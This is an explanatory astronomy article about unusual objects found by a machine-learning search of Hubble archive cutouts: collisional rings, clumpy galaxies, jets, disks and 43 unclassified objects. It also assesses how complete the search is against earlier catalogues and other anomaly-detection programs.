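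LEDA 1313424 may also show what later happens to collisional ring galaxies. In some simulations, they spread into huge, dim disks after about a billion years. Pasha and colleagues found that LEDA 1313424 already resembles giant dim galaxies in its size and its unusually large supply of hydrogen, about 35 billion solar masses. But they also cite a study of several giant dim galaxies that found collisions were unlikely to have produced them.

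AnomalyMatch would probably have missed this galaxy even if the search had included its recent Hubble images. Even the smallest of its nine rings is about 20 arcseconds across, too large to fit in a cutout.

### How common collisional rings are

Perna, Arribas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *GA-NIFS* that about one in 10,000 nearby galaxies has a collisional ring. Estimates of how long the rings last range from about 100 million to 500 million years. Dividing the fraction by the lifetime, as for mergers, suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 5,000 galaxies forms such a ring every billion years.

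At a rate of one in 10,000, the 99.6 million Hubble cutouts would contain about 10,000 collisional rings. The search found two, but it did not necessarily miss thousands, because many cutouts show star fields or duplicate parts of one galaxy, and many others show galaxies too small or faint for a ring to be visible.

Collisions between galaxies were more frequent in the early universe, but Perna and colleagues cite observations and simulations suggesting that collisional rings were about as rare 10 billion years ago as they are now. Astronomers have found few distant examples. The previous record-holder for distance has a redshift of about 2.2, and two more found in 2025 have redshifts of 1.14 and 1.61.

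Perna and colleagues describe GS18660, a candidate collisional ring galaxy at a redshift of 3.08. JWST spectra show its gas rotating and also moving outwards at about 200 kilometres per second. A compact companion is moving away from the galaxy at about 425 kilometres per second, and most of the stars formed in the past 50 million years are in the ring. This is strong evidence for a collision, but the galaxy also has a bar-like structure, so the team cannot completely rule out a resonance ring. Earlier Hubble images had not clearly shown the ring.

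### Euclid's rings with empty centres

During the Euclid lens search, people inspecting images flagged about 20 rings with nothing visible in the middle. Lines and colleagues checked that the rings were not camera artefacts. The centres looked empty in all of Euclid's filters and in available ground-based images. Most of the rings were graded "not a lens", but lenses with invisible centres would be remarkable, so the team considered how lensing might explain the rings.

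An ordinary lens galaxy can be too red to show up well in visible light, but Euclid's infrared images should reveal it. A complicated arrangement of mass can produce an off-centre ring of four images, but this is expected mainly in galaxy clusters, and these rings do not appear to be in clusters. The lens could also be a clump of dark matter or another dark object. Lines and colleagues cannot rule this out in principle, but they know of no observed example on this scale.

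The shapes of the rings also count against lensing. They are generally more elongated than Einstein rings, and many are clumpy, diffuse and lopsided. The team fitted a lens model to one of them and reproduced the broad ring but not its details. A more flexible model might do better, so the mismatch is only modest evidence.

Lines and colleagues think collisions are more likely, mainly because every ring has a companion nearby. A collision can also explain the empty centres, because the expanding wave can leave too few stars behind it for the telescope to detect, or an off-centre impact can push the nucleus into the ring. The team compares the Euclid objects with an earlier catalogue of more than 100 collisional ring candidates, all of which have a plausible intruder.

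DESI has measured redshifts of 0.7718 and 0.7732 for one of the Euclid rings and its companion, a difference in speed of about 240 kilometres per second. The two are about 21 kiloparsecs apart on the sky. They are almost certainly neighbours, so the companion is not a foreground lens producing the ring. An unseen lens in front of both remains possible, but a collision explains the ring, the empty centre and the companion without needing a lens. The other rings still need the same test.

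## The smaller classes, from clumpy galaxies to planet-forming disks

Seven smaller classes contain another 65 objects, 39 of which had no match in the literature search. A single F814W image is weak evidence for most of them, and O'Ryan identified several of the objects only because other astronomers had already studied them.

### Clumpy galaxies

O'Ryan classified 11 objects as clumpy galaxies, six of which had no match. These galaxies are rich in gas and contain large, bright knots of young stars. They are most common at redshifts of about 1 to 3.

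Clumpy galaxies are common at those redshifts. In *The clumpy fraction of galaxies at z=1-9 with JADES*, Puskás, Tacchella and colleagues (2026) found at least one off-centre clump in about 55 percent of galaxies at redshifts of 1 to 2. Among galaxies with more than 10 billion solar masses of stars, the share was about 85 percent. Other estimates of the peak fraction range from 30 to 80 percent, according to *The fraction of clumpy star-forming galaxies in nearby galaxies* (2026), and astronomers disagree on what counts as a clump.

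The Hubble list has so few clumpy galaxies partly because most of them have only one or two clumps. O'Ryan looked for more than one extra core, so a galaxy with a single clump could have ended up among the mergers or the ordinary galaxies.

Hubble can barely resolve the clumps. At redshifts of 1 to 2, each pixel in a cutout covers about 1,300 light-years, and the median clump measured by Puskás and colleagues is only about two pixels across. Gravitational lenses have revealed clumps as small as 30 light-years, so one bright knot in a Hubble image may be a group of smaller clumps. The F814W filter also records light that galaxies this far away emitted as blue or ultraviolet. In simulations that Puskás and colleagues cite, a galaxy whose stars are spread smoothly can look very clumpy in ultraviolet light.

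### How clumps form

A disk with enough gas can break up under its own gravity. Rotation and the random motions of the gas resist this, and astronomers compare the two sides with a number called Toomre's Q:

Q = κσ / (πGΣ)

Here σ is the spread in the gas's speeds, Σ is its mass per unit area, and κ is the rate at which material swings in and out as it orbits. The same in-and-out motion spreads a collisional ring. The gas can fragment where Q is below about 1.

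At 5 kiloparsecs from the centre of a disk that rotates at 200 kilometres per second, Q is about 4 if there are 10 solar masses of gas per square parsec and σ is 10 kilometres per second, as in a calm nearby spiral. In a turbulent early galaxy, σ might be 40 kilometres per second, which gives a Q of 1.7 with 100 solar masses of gas per square parsec and 0.84 with 200.

Clumps can also come from mergers, either because a collision compresses the gas or because the "clump" is the remains of a smaller galaxy. Puskás and colleagues compared the number of clumpy galaxies with the rate of major mergers and found that mergers could account for many of the high-redshift clumpy galaxies with less than about 300 million solar masses of stars. Above about a billion solar masses, there are too many clumpy galaxies for major mergers to explain them all.

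The masses of the clumps are weaker evidence of their origin than some papers imply. The number of clumps per unit of mass varies roughly as M^α, where M is clump mass. If α is −2, there are a tenth as many clumps between 1 and 2 billion solar masses as between 100 and 200 million, and if α is −1.5, there are about a third as many. *Physical properties of star-forming clumps in nearby galaxies from CLAUDS and HSC-SSP* (Popp, Dickinson and colleagues, 2026) reports an α of about −2 for young clumps, and *Clumps in High-Redshift Galaxies* (Zhu, Rieke and colleagues, 2026) reports −1.5. Both teams consider their result consistent with a fragmenting disk, so α cannot be a very strict test of that idea.

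### Whether clumps survive

If a clump holds together for several hundred million years, dynamical friction can bring it to the galaxy's centre, where its stars help build the bulge. But radiation, winds and supernovae from its young stars may blow out its gas and break the clump up within 50 to 100 million years, dispersing its stars through the disk.

Popp and colleagues found evidence that clumps survive in a catalogue of about 710,000 clumps in nearby galaxies. Clumps closer to the centre tend to be older and more massive, as expected if they age and grow as they move inward. Disks are often older towards the centre too, but the clumps show a steeper age trend than the regions between them.

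The evidence from earlier galaxies is more limited. Zhu and colleagues examined about 3,600 galaxies, mostly at redshifts of 2 to 8, and found few young clumps near the centres. However, they had only 12 central clumps to compare, of which four were young (33 percent), against 352 of 790 farther out (45 percent). In tests with artificial clumps, they recovered only about half or fewer of the central ones. If all the real central clumps they missed were young, the young share near the centres could be as high as 66 to 73 percent, which would reverse the trend.

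Zhu and colleagues also found a median clump age of about 500 million years, but they warn against relying on the ages because older stars in the surrounding disk contribute to the measured light. Reliable ages that old would be strong evidence that clumps survive.

Whether a clump survives may depend on its mass. In *The Stellar Mass and Age Distributions of Star-Forming Clumps*, Sok, Muzzin and colleagues (2025) used JWST images of about 4,500 galaxies and found that low-mass clumps make up a smaller share of older clumps than of younger ones. They infer that massive clumps survive while stellar feedback destroys many of the small ones. This is plausible, though small old clumps are also the hardest to detect.

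In *The birth and fate of stellar clumps in super-early galaxies* (2026), simulated clumps migrate inward but lose stars to tidal forces and eventually disperse. Even if most clumps reach the centre, they may supply only part of the bulge, because they typically hold 1 to 20 percent of a galaxy's stellar mass, according to *The MICADO first light imager for the ELT* (2026).

The 11 Hubble galaxies will not settle the question. Estimating the ages of their clumps would require images through several more filters, and JWST surveys already provide such images for thousands of other galaxies.

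### The "high redshift" galaxies

O'Ryan labelled 28 objects as high-redshift galaxies, 21 of them without a match. The label is misleading, because O'Ryan used it for sources so faint and noisy that their shapes were hard to make out. O'Ryan and Gómez describe the class as lying beyond a redshift of 1, but give no redshifts for the objects in it. They checked the objects that had references and found them representative of high-redshift galaxies. This gives the label some support, but at most seven objects had references, and distant galaxies may be more likely than other faint sources to have papers written about them.

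A faint galaxy may be small or dusty rather than distant, but the F814W filter does set an upper limit on distance. At high redshift, hydrogen gas absorbs nearly all the light that a galaxy emits at wavelengths shorter than 121.6 nanometres. For a galaxy at a redshift of 7, this cutoff is observed at 973 nanometres, just beyond the red end of the filter, so none of the 28 can have a redshift much higher than 7.

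Astronomers use the same cutoff to find very distant galaxies, which disappear in bluer filters but remain visible in redder ones. They then confirm the redshift with a spectrum. The current record redshift is 14.44, according to *How JWST is Revolutionizing Our View of Early Galaxy Formation* (2026).

Even redshifts estimated from images in several filters can be wrong. The same review describes CEERS-93316, which JWST images suggested was at a redshift of about 16, roughly 240 million years after the Big Bang. A spectrum put it at 4.91, nearly a billion years later. It was a dusty galaxy whose strong emission lines had looked like the cutoff in the images. The Hubble candidates have images in only one filter, so "faint, disturbed galaxies" would be a safer name for the 21 without references. Matching their positions with existing redshift catalogues would be an easy way to start sorting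 them.

The list also contains one submillimetre galaxy, already the subject of many papers. Dust in such a galaxy absorbs most of the light from its young stars and re-emits it at far longer wavelengths, which cosmic expansion stretches to just under a millimetre. F814W images cannot show this light, so O'Ryan could identify the galaxy only from published work.

### Active nuclei

Most large galaxies have a massive black hole at the centre. Gas that falls towards it forms a spinning disk, heats up through friction and shines. If the black hole takes in one solar mass of gas a year and 10 percent of that mass is turned into energy, the disk is as bright as about 1.5 trillion Suns and can outshine the rest of the galaxy.

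O'Ryan classified eight galaxies as having active nuclei, based on a bright point at the centre, published evidence or both. One of the eight has no reference according to the paper's text, but four have none according to its table, so between one and four of the classifications may depend on the image alone.

A bright point is weak evidence of an active nucleus because a dense star cluster, a burst of star formation or a foreground star can look the same. A galaxy that does have an active nucleus can also be wrongly rejected. One of the false positives was an ordinary-looking galaxy with a bright core, which O'Ryan and Gómez say could be an active nucleus.

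A spectrum is a much better test. Gas close to the black hole moves at thousands of kilometres per second, so the Doppler effect spreads its light over a range of wavelengths. A speed of 3,000 kilometres per second shifts the red line of hydrogen at 656 nanometres by about 6.6 nanometres in either direction. *EPOCHS-DR2 I* (2026) describes how JWST spectra have revealed active nuclei in early galaxies through such broad lines. X-rays or changes in brightness over months or years can also reveal an active nucleus.

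Four more active nuclei would add little to existing samples because such nuclei are common. They would be more interesting if their galaxies also turned out to be merging or losing gas to a cluster.

### Jets in visible light

Some black holes also launch narrow jets of particles at close to the speed of light. Jets and bright nuclei do not always occur together. The nearby galaxy M87, for example, has the best-known jet, but its nucleus is only about as bright as a billion Suns.

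Electrons in a jet spiral around magnetic field lines and give off synchrotron radiation, which ranges from radio waves to X-rays. Astronomers know of hundreds of large radio jets but had seen only about three dozen in visible light by the mid-2000s, according to *Optical Polarimetry of the Jets of Nearby Radio Galaxies*.

One reason is that an electron needs more energy to emit visible light than radio waves, and it loses that energy faster. *HST Observations of the Optical Jets* gives a lifetime of about 1,000 years for electrons emitting near-ultraviolet light in a typical magnetic field. In the same field, the lifetime is proportional to 1/√ν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation, so electrons that emit radio waves at a millionth of that frequency last about a million years.

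An electron can travel at most 1,000 light-years in 1,000 years, yet some visible jets are tens of thousands of light-years long. Something must keep accelerating particles along the way, which is the main reason these jets interest astronomers. Shocks or sudden rearrangements of magnetic fields could be responsible. M87 is close enough for astronomers to watch individual bright knots in its jet change. Two knots faded in X-rays between 2012 and 2025, and *Resolving the temporal evolution of M87 jet with ≲0.1-arcsec Chandra observations* (2026) calculates how strong the magnetic field must be if energy loss caused the fading.

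Starlight also hides jets. In *The infrared jet of M87 observed with JWST*, Röder, Wielgus and colleagues (2025) had to subtract a model of the galaxy to isolate its jet. At 900 nanometres, the jet contributed only about 0.4 percent of the light in the image, though a few overexposed pixels make this a lower limit. Visible jets may also be undercounted, since few surveys have looked for them. *Optical Polarimetry of the Jets of Nearby Radio Galaxies* reports that searches of quasars with known radio jets detected visible or X-ray emission from 60 to 70 percent of them.

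O'Ryan classified 13 objects as galaxies with jets, eight of them without a match. Those eight would be a useful addition to a small population if they are real, but the evidence for them is slight. O'Ryan and Gómez write that they recognised the type from two galaxies with known jets and then found similar shapes, although their table lists five of the 13 as referenced. They describe many of the features as "a small jet or object moving away from the galactic core". A tidal tail, a satellite galaxy or an edge-on background galaxy could also fit that description.

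The size, at least, is reasonable. M87's jet spans about 24 arcseconds, too long for a cutout, but at a redshift of 0.1 it would span about 1 arcsecond, or roughly 20 pixels.

Radio images are the obvious next test, and radio surveys may already cover some of the eight. A visible jet should line up with a radio jet, and *Multifrequency Radiation of Extragalactic Large-Scale Jets* reports that the visible part is always the shorter of the two. The visible jet should also normally appear on only one side of the galaxy, because light from a jet moving towards us looks much brighter. An approaching jet travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light, 30 degrees from our line of sight, would look roughly 300 times as bright as the receding one. Polarization can also help, since synchrotron light is often strongly polarized, unlike ordinary starlight.

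### Two galaxies with supernovae

The table lists two galaxies that hosted a supernova (the explosion of a star), both already in the literature. In a single image, a supernova looks like a point of light, which could also be a star cluster or a foreground star. Astronomers recognise it by comparing images from different dates or by taking a spectrum before it fades.

The data release by O'Ryan and Gómez lists only one object in this class and calls it a supernova remnant. A remnant is the cloud of debris left by a supernova and can last for thousands of years, so "supernova" and "supernova remnant" are not interchangeable. Anyone using the class should check the original papers on both objects.

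### Edge-on planet-forming disks

The search began with edge-on planet-forming disks, but the final list contains only two, both already known.

A young star is often surrounded by a rotating disk of gas and dust left over from its formation. When we see the disk from the side, the thick dust in the middle blocks the star and appears as a dark lane. Starlight still reaches the upper and lower surfaces, where dust scatters some of it towards us. The disk gets thicker farther from the star, so the two bright surfaces curve away from the lane like the wings of a butterfly or the halves of a hamburger bun.

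An edge-on galaxy with a dust lane can look like a planet-forming disk, and so can the gas thrown off by a dying star. Narrow jets at right angles to the lane would favour a young star. Measuring the gas's motion with a radio telescope is a more decisive test. In a disk around a star, orbital speed falls with the square root of distance from the star, so gas four times as far out moves half as fast, whereas in most of a spiral galaxy the speed stays nearly constant.

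Edge-on disks are valuable because they reveal how gas and dust are layered. Fine dust drifts with the gas, while larger grains sink towards the middle, a process called settling. A standard approximation for the thickness of the dust layer is

H_dust = H_gas √[α / (α + St)]

Here α is the strength of the turbulence that stirs up the dust, and St describes how weakly the gas drags on a grain. St is close to zero for fine dust and larger for pebbles. If α is 0.0001 and St is 0.01, the pebble layer is a tenth as thick as the gas. Pebbles in a thin layer can gather more easily into the building blocks of planets.

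A Hubble image shows mainly the fine dust near the disk's surfaces. Astronomers observe the disk at millimetre wavelengths to find the pebbles, then compare the thickness of the dust and pebble layers to work out how turbulent the gas is. This comparison relies on an edge-on view, because the layers would overlap if the disk were seen face-on.

Real disks can be much messier than this. Hubble images of IRAS 23077+6707, nicknamed Dracula's Chivito, show filaments rising far above one side of the disk and a sharp edge on the other side. NASA suggests that gas and dust may have fallen in recently, or that the disk is interacting with its surroundings. It is the largest known planet-forming disk, and its estimated mass of 10 to 30 Jupiters is enough to make several giant planets.

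The search would probably have missed this disk even if the archive had included the new images. The disk is nearly 400 billion miles across and about 1,000 light-years away, so it spans 14 arcseconds on the sky, almost twice the width of a cutout. Smaller disks fit easily. A disk 400 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun would span about 1 arcsecond in the Orion star-forming region.

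Known disks in the training set could explain why the search rediscovered so few, but not why it found no new ones, since training examples should have helped. O'Ryan and Gómez's other reason is much more convincing. Astronomers have often observed these disks at other wavelengths or with an older Hubble camera, so few appear in the F814W images. The disks also rarely appear by chance in the background of other observations, as distant galaxies can, because they are small, faint and confined to regions where stars have recently formed.

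## Objects that fit no class

O'Ryan put 207 of the 1,339 objects into two catch-all classes, 164 as odd galaxies and 43 as unknown objects. The odd galaxies are recognisable as galaxies but have distorted shapes. O'Ryan could not identify the unknown objects, and some may not be galaxies.

Press accounts can make it hard to tell the 43 unclassified objects from the full set of more than 1,300 finds. ESA/Hubble mentions "several dozen objects that defied classification altogether", meaning only the 43. Scientific American calls what seem to be the same objects "oddball", while NASA describes all the finds as having "an odd appearance".

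### The 164 odd galaxies

O'Ryan and Gómez used "odd" for galaxies that were too irregular to count as ordinary but lacked the features required for any other class. Many are in clusters, where stripping, mergers or repeated fast passes by other galaxies (called harassment) can distort them. Others are irregular galaxies outside clusters, which may have scored highly because they look like the mergers in the training set.

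O'Ryan and Gómez also write that no literature helps classify these galaxies, but their table lists 60 of the 164 as referenced. The papers on those 60 may give a distance or brightness without discussing the galaxy's shape. Reading them would be an easy way to start sorting the class.

### The 43 unknown objects

An object "defies classification" if one astronomer could not fit it into the paper's scheme using a small image through one filter, with no published work to help. The label does not imply that specialists in several fields also tried to explain the object and failed.

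The shapes are especially hard to interpret without distances. A curved streak 2 arcseconds long would measure about 6,000 light-years at a redshift of 0.05 and about 52,000 at a redshift of 1. If it surrounded a star 1,000 light-years away, it would be about 600 times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

O'Ryan and Gómez suggest that many of the unknown objects could be jellyfish galaxies because they seem to be losing gas, although they do not lie in a dense cluster. This is doubtful, since a stripped appearance is a much less reliable sign outside clusters. It is also hard to rule out a cluster when redshifts are missing, because a sparse or distant one may not be obvious in an image. Other unknown objects have curved shapes that the classification scheme does not cover.

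ESA/Hubble's *An anomaly from Hubble's archive* (2026) shows one of the 43 objects, in the constellation Cetus, and calls it a "bi-polar galaxy". Two arcs of light curve out from the top of a small, blotchy disk and rejoin it at the bottom, forming a lobe on each side. A caption in CERN Courier compares it to the Starship Enterprise.

NASA describes the same picture more plainly, as a face-on spiral with faint, broad arcs on either side. This suggests an ordinary explanation, since two spiral arms could form such loops if they curled far enough around. ESA/Hubble lists images of the object at 606 and 814 nanometres, so astronomers can already compare the colours of the arcs and the disk.

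### How to identify an unexplained object

The first step is to check whether the object is real. Light from a bright star can reflect inside a camera and leave a pale loop or arc, and a passing satellite can leave a streak. If Hubble photographs the field again at a different angle, a real object stays in the same place on the sky, while an artefact usually moves or disappears.

Probably few of the 43 unclassified objects are artefacts. In *Identifying Scientifically Interesting Galaxies with Vision-Language Models*, Cheng, Koblischke and Bovy (2026) used a general-purpose AI model to rank 20,000 similar Hubble cutouts by scientific interest. Only four of the top 200 mainly showed an artefact. The share could be higher among objects that nobody can explain.

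Next, astronomers can look for images through other Hubble filters and from other telescopes. Colours can help distinguish a tidal tail from a stripped one, or a lensed arc from part of the central galaxy. A feature that is bright in only one filter is probably glowing gas. Wider images can reveal a companion or cluster outside the cutout.

An image in one extra filter can rule out a wrong distance. *Discovery of a gravitational arc candidate at photometric redshift 1.4* (2026) describes an arc in JWST images of a galaxy cluster. The arc's redshift is probably between 1.2 and 1.7, which places it behind the cluster. Measuring its brightness as if it were a single point would suggest a very high redshift, but the arc also appears in a blue Hubble image, where a galaxy that distant would be invisible.

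A spectrum can then give a more precise redshift and show whether the object is in our own galaxy. Shape can be misleading here too. The object in ESA's *He2-90* looks like a young star with jets, but astronomers class it as a planetary nebula, the glowing remains of a dying star. Hubble's observations suggest that this classification may also be wrong.

A spectrum can show whether the curve in a curved object lies behind the central galaxy. It can also show whether a tailed object's suspected companion is at the same distance, and how the gas in the tail is moving. Redshifts helped in this way with Euclid's rings with empty centres, showing that one has a true neighbour.

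Astronomers can still disagree about what a spectrum shows. In *A redshift of z=3.20 for the bright arc*, Smail, Richard and Ebeling (2026) dispute another team's redshift of 0.82 for an arc behind a galaxy cluster. They argue that the 22 strongest features in the spectrum fit only a redshift of 3.20. The cluster is at 0.62, so it would need about three times as much mass to bend the arc's light by the same angle if the arc were at 0.82 rather than 3.20.

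The last step is to model the object. For a possible lens, astronomers test whether a reasonable amount of mass could produce the curve. *The SL2S Galaxy-scale Gravitational Lens Sample. I* (2012) reports one candidate that the team discarded because no simple arrangement of mass could explain it. For a tail, astronomers can simulate a collision or calculate whether the surrounding gas could strip gas from the galaxy. If the gas in a small group is a tenth as dense as in a cluster and the galaxy moves a third as fast, the pressure on the galaxy is only about 1 percent of what it would be in the cluster.

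Some objects remain uncertain even after modelling. *The SL2S Galaxy-scale Lens Sample. V* (2014) describes a stretched blue object that a spectrum showed to be behind a galaxy. The lens model predicted no second image, and the ground-based data were not enough to determine whether the object was strongly lensed.

### Hanny's Voorwerp

In 2007, Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher volunteering for Galaxy Zoo, noticed a strange blob near the spiral galaxy IC 2497. It became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch word for "object". Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues describe their investigation of it in *Galaxy Zoo* (2009).

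The blob was bright in only one of the original survey's five filters, the one that covers blue-green light. Deeper images from another telescope showed a lumpy cloud with a round hole about 16,000 light-years across. Spectra explained the colour by showing that about half the light in the blue-green filter came from a single emission line of oxygen. The blob was therefore mostly glowing gas, with only indirect hints of stars. Its speed along our line of sight differed from that of IC 2497 by only about 270 kilometres per second, which suggests that the two belong together.

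The gas was so highly ionized that it needed a powerful source of radiation, such as a quasar, but Lintott and colleagues detected no X-rays from IC 2497. They considered that dust might hide an active nucleus from us but not block its radiation from reaching the cloud. They thought it more likely that the nucleus had been a quasar that faded within the past 100,000 years.

A faded quasar can still appear to light up a cloud because its light takes time to reach the cloud. The Voorwerp is about 80,000 light-years from IC 2497. If both are equally far from us, the cloud we see is lit by light that left the galaxy's nucleus about 80,000 years before the light we now receive directly from it.

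Whether the nucleus was hidden or had faded was debated for several years. *Hanny's Voorwerp* (2010) used radio observations to argue for a hidden nucleus. *Hanny's Voorwerp* (2011) describes the opposing X-ray evidence, which suggested that the nucleus had dimmed by a factor of at least 100 within 70,000 years. *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (2012), by Keel, Lintott, van Arkel and colleagues, then reported Hubble observations of the system. Fading is now the usual explanation.

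The Hubble list could contain similar clouds. At redshifts of about 0.4 to 0.9, their strong oxygen line would fall within the F814W filter. At a redshift of 0.6, a cloud as large as Hanny's Voorwerp would be about 6 arcseconds long and would fit in a cutout, but it would look much fainter. A single grey image could not show whether its light came from gas or stars. O'Ryan and Gómez list Voorwerps among the rare objects in their introduction but have no class for them, so O'Ryan might have labelled one as odd or unknown.

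### Gems of the Galaxy Zoos

Galaxy Zoo volunteers found many other strange galaxies, most of which would not have justified a Hubble project of their own. In *Gems of the Galaxy Zoos*, Keel, Tate and colleagues (2022) recall joking that their proposal should read "We have a bunch of weird galaxies, and need a closer look". When STScI invited proposals in 2017 to fill short gaps in Hubble's schedule, the team submitted much the same idea. O'Ryan is one of the paper's authors.

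The gaps lasted about 12 to 25 minutes, long enough for an 11-minute exposure. The team had about 1,100 possible targets for 300 places, and in many categories the public voted on which targets to include. When a gap came up, Hubble observed a target close to where it was already pointing. It had imaged 193 of the 300 by September 2023.

Many of the targets had only blurry images from the ground, and a sharper picture could be enough to identify them. One object on the list of possible collisional and polar rings turned out to be a nearly complete Einstein ring around a group of galaxies. A Hubble image of one close red and blue pair showed two galaxies interacting. The team had first suspected that such pairs were stars in front of galaxies.

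A similar programme would probably help the 43 unknown objects less, because they already have sharp Hubble images. Exposing each for 11 minutes through a bluer filter would take about eight hours in total and provide useful colours, but astronomers would still need spectra to measure redshifts.

### New kinds of object or familiar ones poorly seen

No one appears to have published an identification of any of the 43 since the January 2026 announcement. In March, O'Ryan and Gómez wrote in CERN Courier that the objects "remain unknown objects to this day". Cheng and colleagues used the catalogue in October to test AI models, but did not identify the unknown objects. Someone may have studied one without realising it was on the list.

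The 43 may include a new kind of object. O'Ryan could not classify them, even though he had already inspected thousands of interacting galaxies for the 2023 catalogue. Hanny's Voorwerp and the Green Peas also show that people can notice something important in an image before anyone understands it.

Most of the 43 unclassified objects are probably familiar ones that are hard to recognise in these images. The explanations O'Ryan and Gómez suggest mostly involve known processes, and because the network learned from training examples, it is more likely to find familiar shapes than completely new ones. The lack of published work on these objects is only weak evidence that they are new, as it is for the rest of the list.

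Other searches also find objects that fit no class. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) found 799 unusual objects among 10,000 Euclid images. It classified 202 as ring galaxies, but some of the others had shapes outside the conventional classes.

Several objects with the same unexplained shape would be better evidence of a new class than one very strange object. The Green Peas became a recognised class because volunteers found many small green galaxies, and spectra showed that most were forming stars intensely. A good way to look for a similar pattern would be to group the curved objects among the 43 by shape, then measure their redshifts.

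## What the search missed and how the catalogue can be used

Earlier searches of the Hubble archive give only a rough idea of what share of the unusual objects in the 99.6 million cutouts reached the final list. For mergers, it was probably less than 4 percent. The list is a good source of individual objects to study, but it cannot be used to measure how common each type is.

### Where the search could lose objects

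| Reason for the loss | Objects most affected |
|---|---|
| The galaxy is too large for the cutout | Nearby jets, rings, jellyfish galaxies and lensing clusters |
| The important features are too faint | Jellyfish tails and the remains of old mergers |
| Another anomaly lies within 10 arcseconds | Lenses and distorted galaxies in crowded clusters |
| The cutout ranked below the top 5,000 | All classes, especially mergers and overlapping pairs |
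| The shape is unlike any training example | New kinds of object |

The small cutouts are a particular problem for nearby galaxies. For example, the source catalogue splits M87 into several entries. The galaxies with jets that O'Ryan and Gómez found are all much smaller than M87.

Merging entries within 10 arcseconds of each other can also remove real objects. *Hubble Asteroid Hunter* (Garvin, Kruk and colleagues, 2022) lists two top-grade lens candidates in Hubble images that are only 7.3 arcseconds apart, both visible through the F814W filter. If both had ranked in the top 5,000, O'Ryan and Gómez's method would have merged them into one entry.

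### Mergers already known from the same images

O'Ryan's 2023 catalogue of interacting galaxies is the best available test of the new list's completeness because it came from nearly the same cutouts. It contains 21,926 systems, compared with 629 mergers on the new list. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report the overlap, but those 629 could make up at most 2.9 percent of the earlier catalogue.

The 2023 project used 126 million cutouts, so the later search may not have included some of its systems. If that search left out a proportional share of them, the figure rises to 3.6 percent. The true share is probably lower, because O'Ryan and colleagues estimate that their own strict threshold excluded about half of the interacting galaxies.

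The two searches differed mainly in how far down the ranking O'Ryan looked, so their results do not mean that AnomalyMatch is bad at recognising mergers. In 2023, 195,688 cutouts passed the threshold. After removing duplicates and likely mistakes, O'Ryan inspected 27,720 candidates by eye, about 20 times as many as in the later search.

O'Ryan also set aside other interesting objects during the 2023 inspection, which allows a rougher comparison for the smaller classes.

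| Class | Set aside in 2023 | On the new list |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping galaxies | 221 | 39 |
| Lenses of all kinds | 189 | 184 |
| Active nuclei and quasars | 35 | 8 |
| Galaxies with jets | 25 | 13 |
| Jellyfish galaxies | 18 | 35 |
| Edge-on planet-forming disks | 9 | 2 |
| Ring galaxies | 6 | 14 |
| Unknown objects | 6 | 43 |

The numbers for overlapping galaxies and planet-forming disks show that the new search missed many objects O'Ryan had already found, though neither column is a complete count. The 2023 list is the better starting point for studying dust with overlapping galaxies.

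The missing disks are more surprising, since finding disks was the original goal of the new search. At least seven of the nine from 2023 are missing from the disk class on the new list. So is at least one of the three disks in the initial training set, even though the network had learned to score it close to 1. O'Ryan may have reclassified some of them, because no published work supported the identification of seven of the nine.

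### Lenses found by volunteers

Garvin and colleagues used a website where volunteers looking for asteroid trails in Hubble images could also tag possible gravitational lenses. The 11,482 volunteers inspected 145,396 images, most much larger than the AnomalyMatch cutouts, and ten people saw each image.

The team checked 2,354 tagged images and found 417 lenses or candidates. Of these, 165 had been the targets of Hubble observations. Nobody had published 198 of the remaining 252. The team graded 45 of these new candidates as almost certain lenses, 74 as highly probable and 79 as possible.

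The volunteers' search covered more filters, a second camera and observations up to 2020, so AnomalyMatch could not have found all the same lenses. A fair test would check how many of the volunteers' lenses in the 99.6 million cutouts reached the top 5,000. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report such a test.

The volunteers' list is incomplete too. Garvin and colleagues scaled a forecast for the Euclid telescope to the area they searched and estimated that it should contain about 300 lenses. The volunteers found about 240 in visible-light images. Garvin and colleagues could not measure completeness directly because their images varied in depth and filter.

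An earlier search by experts covered part of the same archive and found 49 candidates, but only seven are also on the volunteers' list. The experts considered 16 of their candidates secure, and the volunteers found four of those. The experts missed eight of the volunteers' top-grade lenses. Because the two visual searches found so few of the same candidates, both probably missed many lenses.

### Shapes the network had not learned

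In their preprint, O'Ryan and Gómez wrote that AnomalyMatch "excelled" at finding types of anomaly that had no training examples. In the published paper, they are more cautious and acknowledge that anomalies with "fundamentally different morphologies from our training set would likely be missed".

The paper's best evidence for the original claim is the lensed quasars, which scored highly before the network was given a labelled example of one. But parts of a lensed quasar's shape would have been familiar. Its bright points surround a galaxy, as a lensed arc does, and can resemble the multiple cores of a merger. The high scores therefore show that the network can recognise a new combination of familiar features, but they are little evidence of whether it would detect something entirely different.

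The standard tests do not show whether AnomalyMatch can find kinds of anomaly that were missing from its training set. Gómez and colleagues also tried the software on miniImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. After three rounds of labelling, 76 percent of the images it ranked in the top 1 percent were anomalies. This shows that the method works beyond astronomy, but the network started with five to ten labelled examples of the anomalies it had to find. A better test would leave one class out of the training set and check how highly its members rank.

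### What other anomaly searches found

Mergers also dominated an earlier search of about 4 million galaxies with the program Astronomaly. Of the 2,000 highest-ranked images, 1,635 showed anomalies, nearly all of them mergers. Only eight were lens candidates. In *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery*, Grespan, Verma and colleagues (2026) attribute this to mergers being far more common than lenses.

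They used a newer version of the program, called Protege, to look only for lenses among 3.7 million bright galaxies from a ground-based survey. After inspecting 3,000 images, they had 34 good candidates. They then looked at the galaxies most similar to those 34, which raised the total to 140, including 81 new ones. But they recovered only about 22 percent of the good candidates already known in that survey.

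Sreejith and Nichol compared Protege and Astronomaly with a third program, PineForest, in September 2026. All three work from numerical features that other software has already extracted from the data, and all learn from a user's labels:

- PineForest builds many random decision trees, keeps those that quickly separate labelled anomalies from ordinary objects, and replaces the rest.
- Astronomaly first ranks objects by how unusual they are, then learns to predict the scores a user would give them.
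- Protege also predicts the user's scores, but it shows the user some objects it is unsure about as well as those it expects to be interesting.

Sreejith and Nichol counted how many objects of interest each program found among the first 100 that a user inspected.

| Program | Variable stars, from records of brightness | Merging or disturbed galaxies, from Euclid images |
|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
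| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

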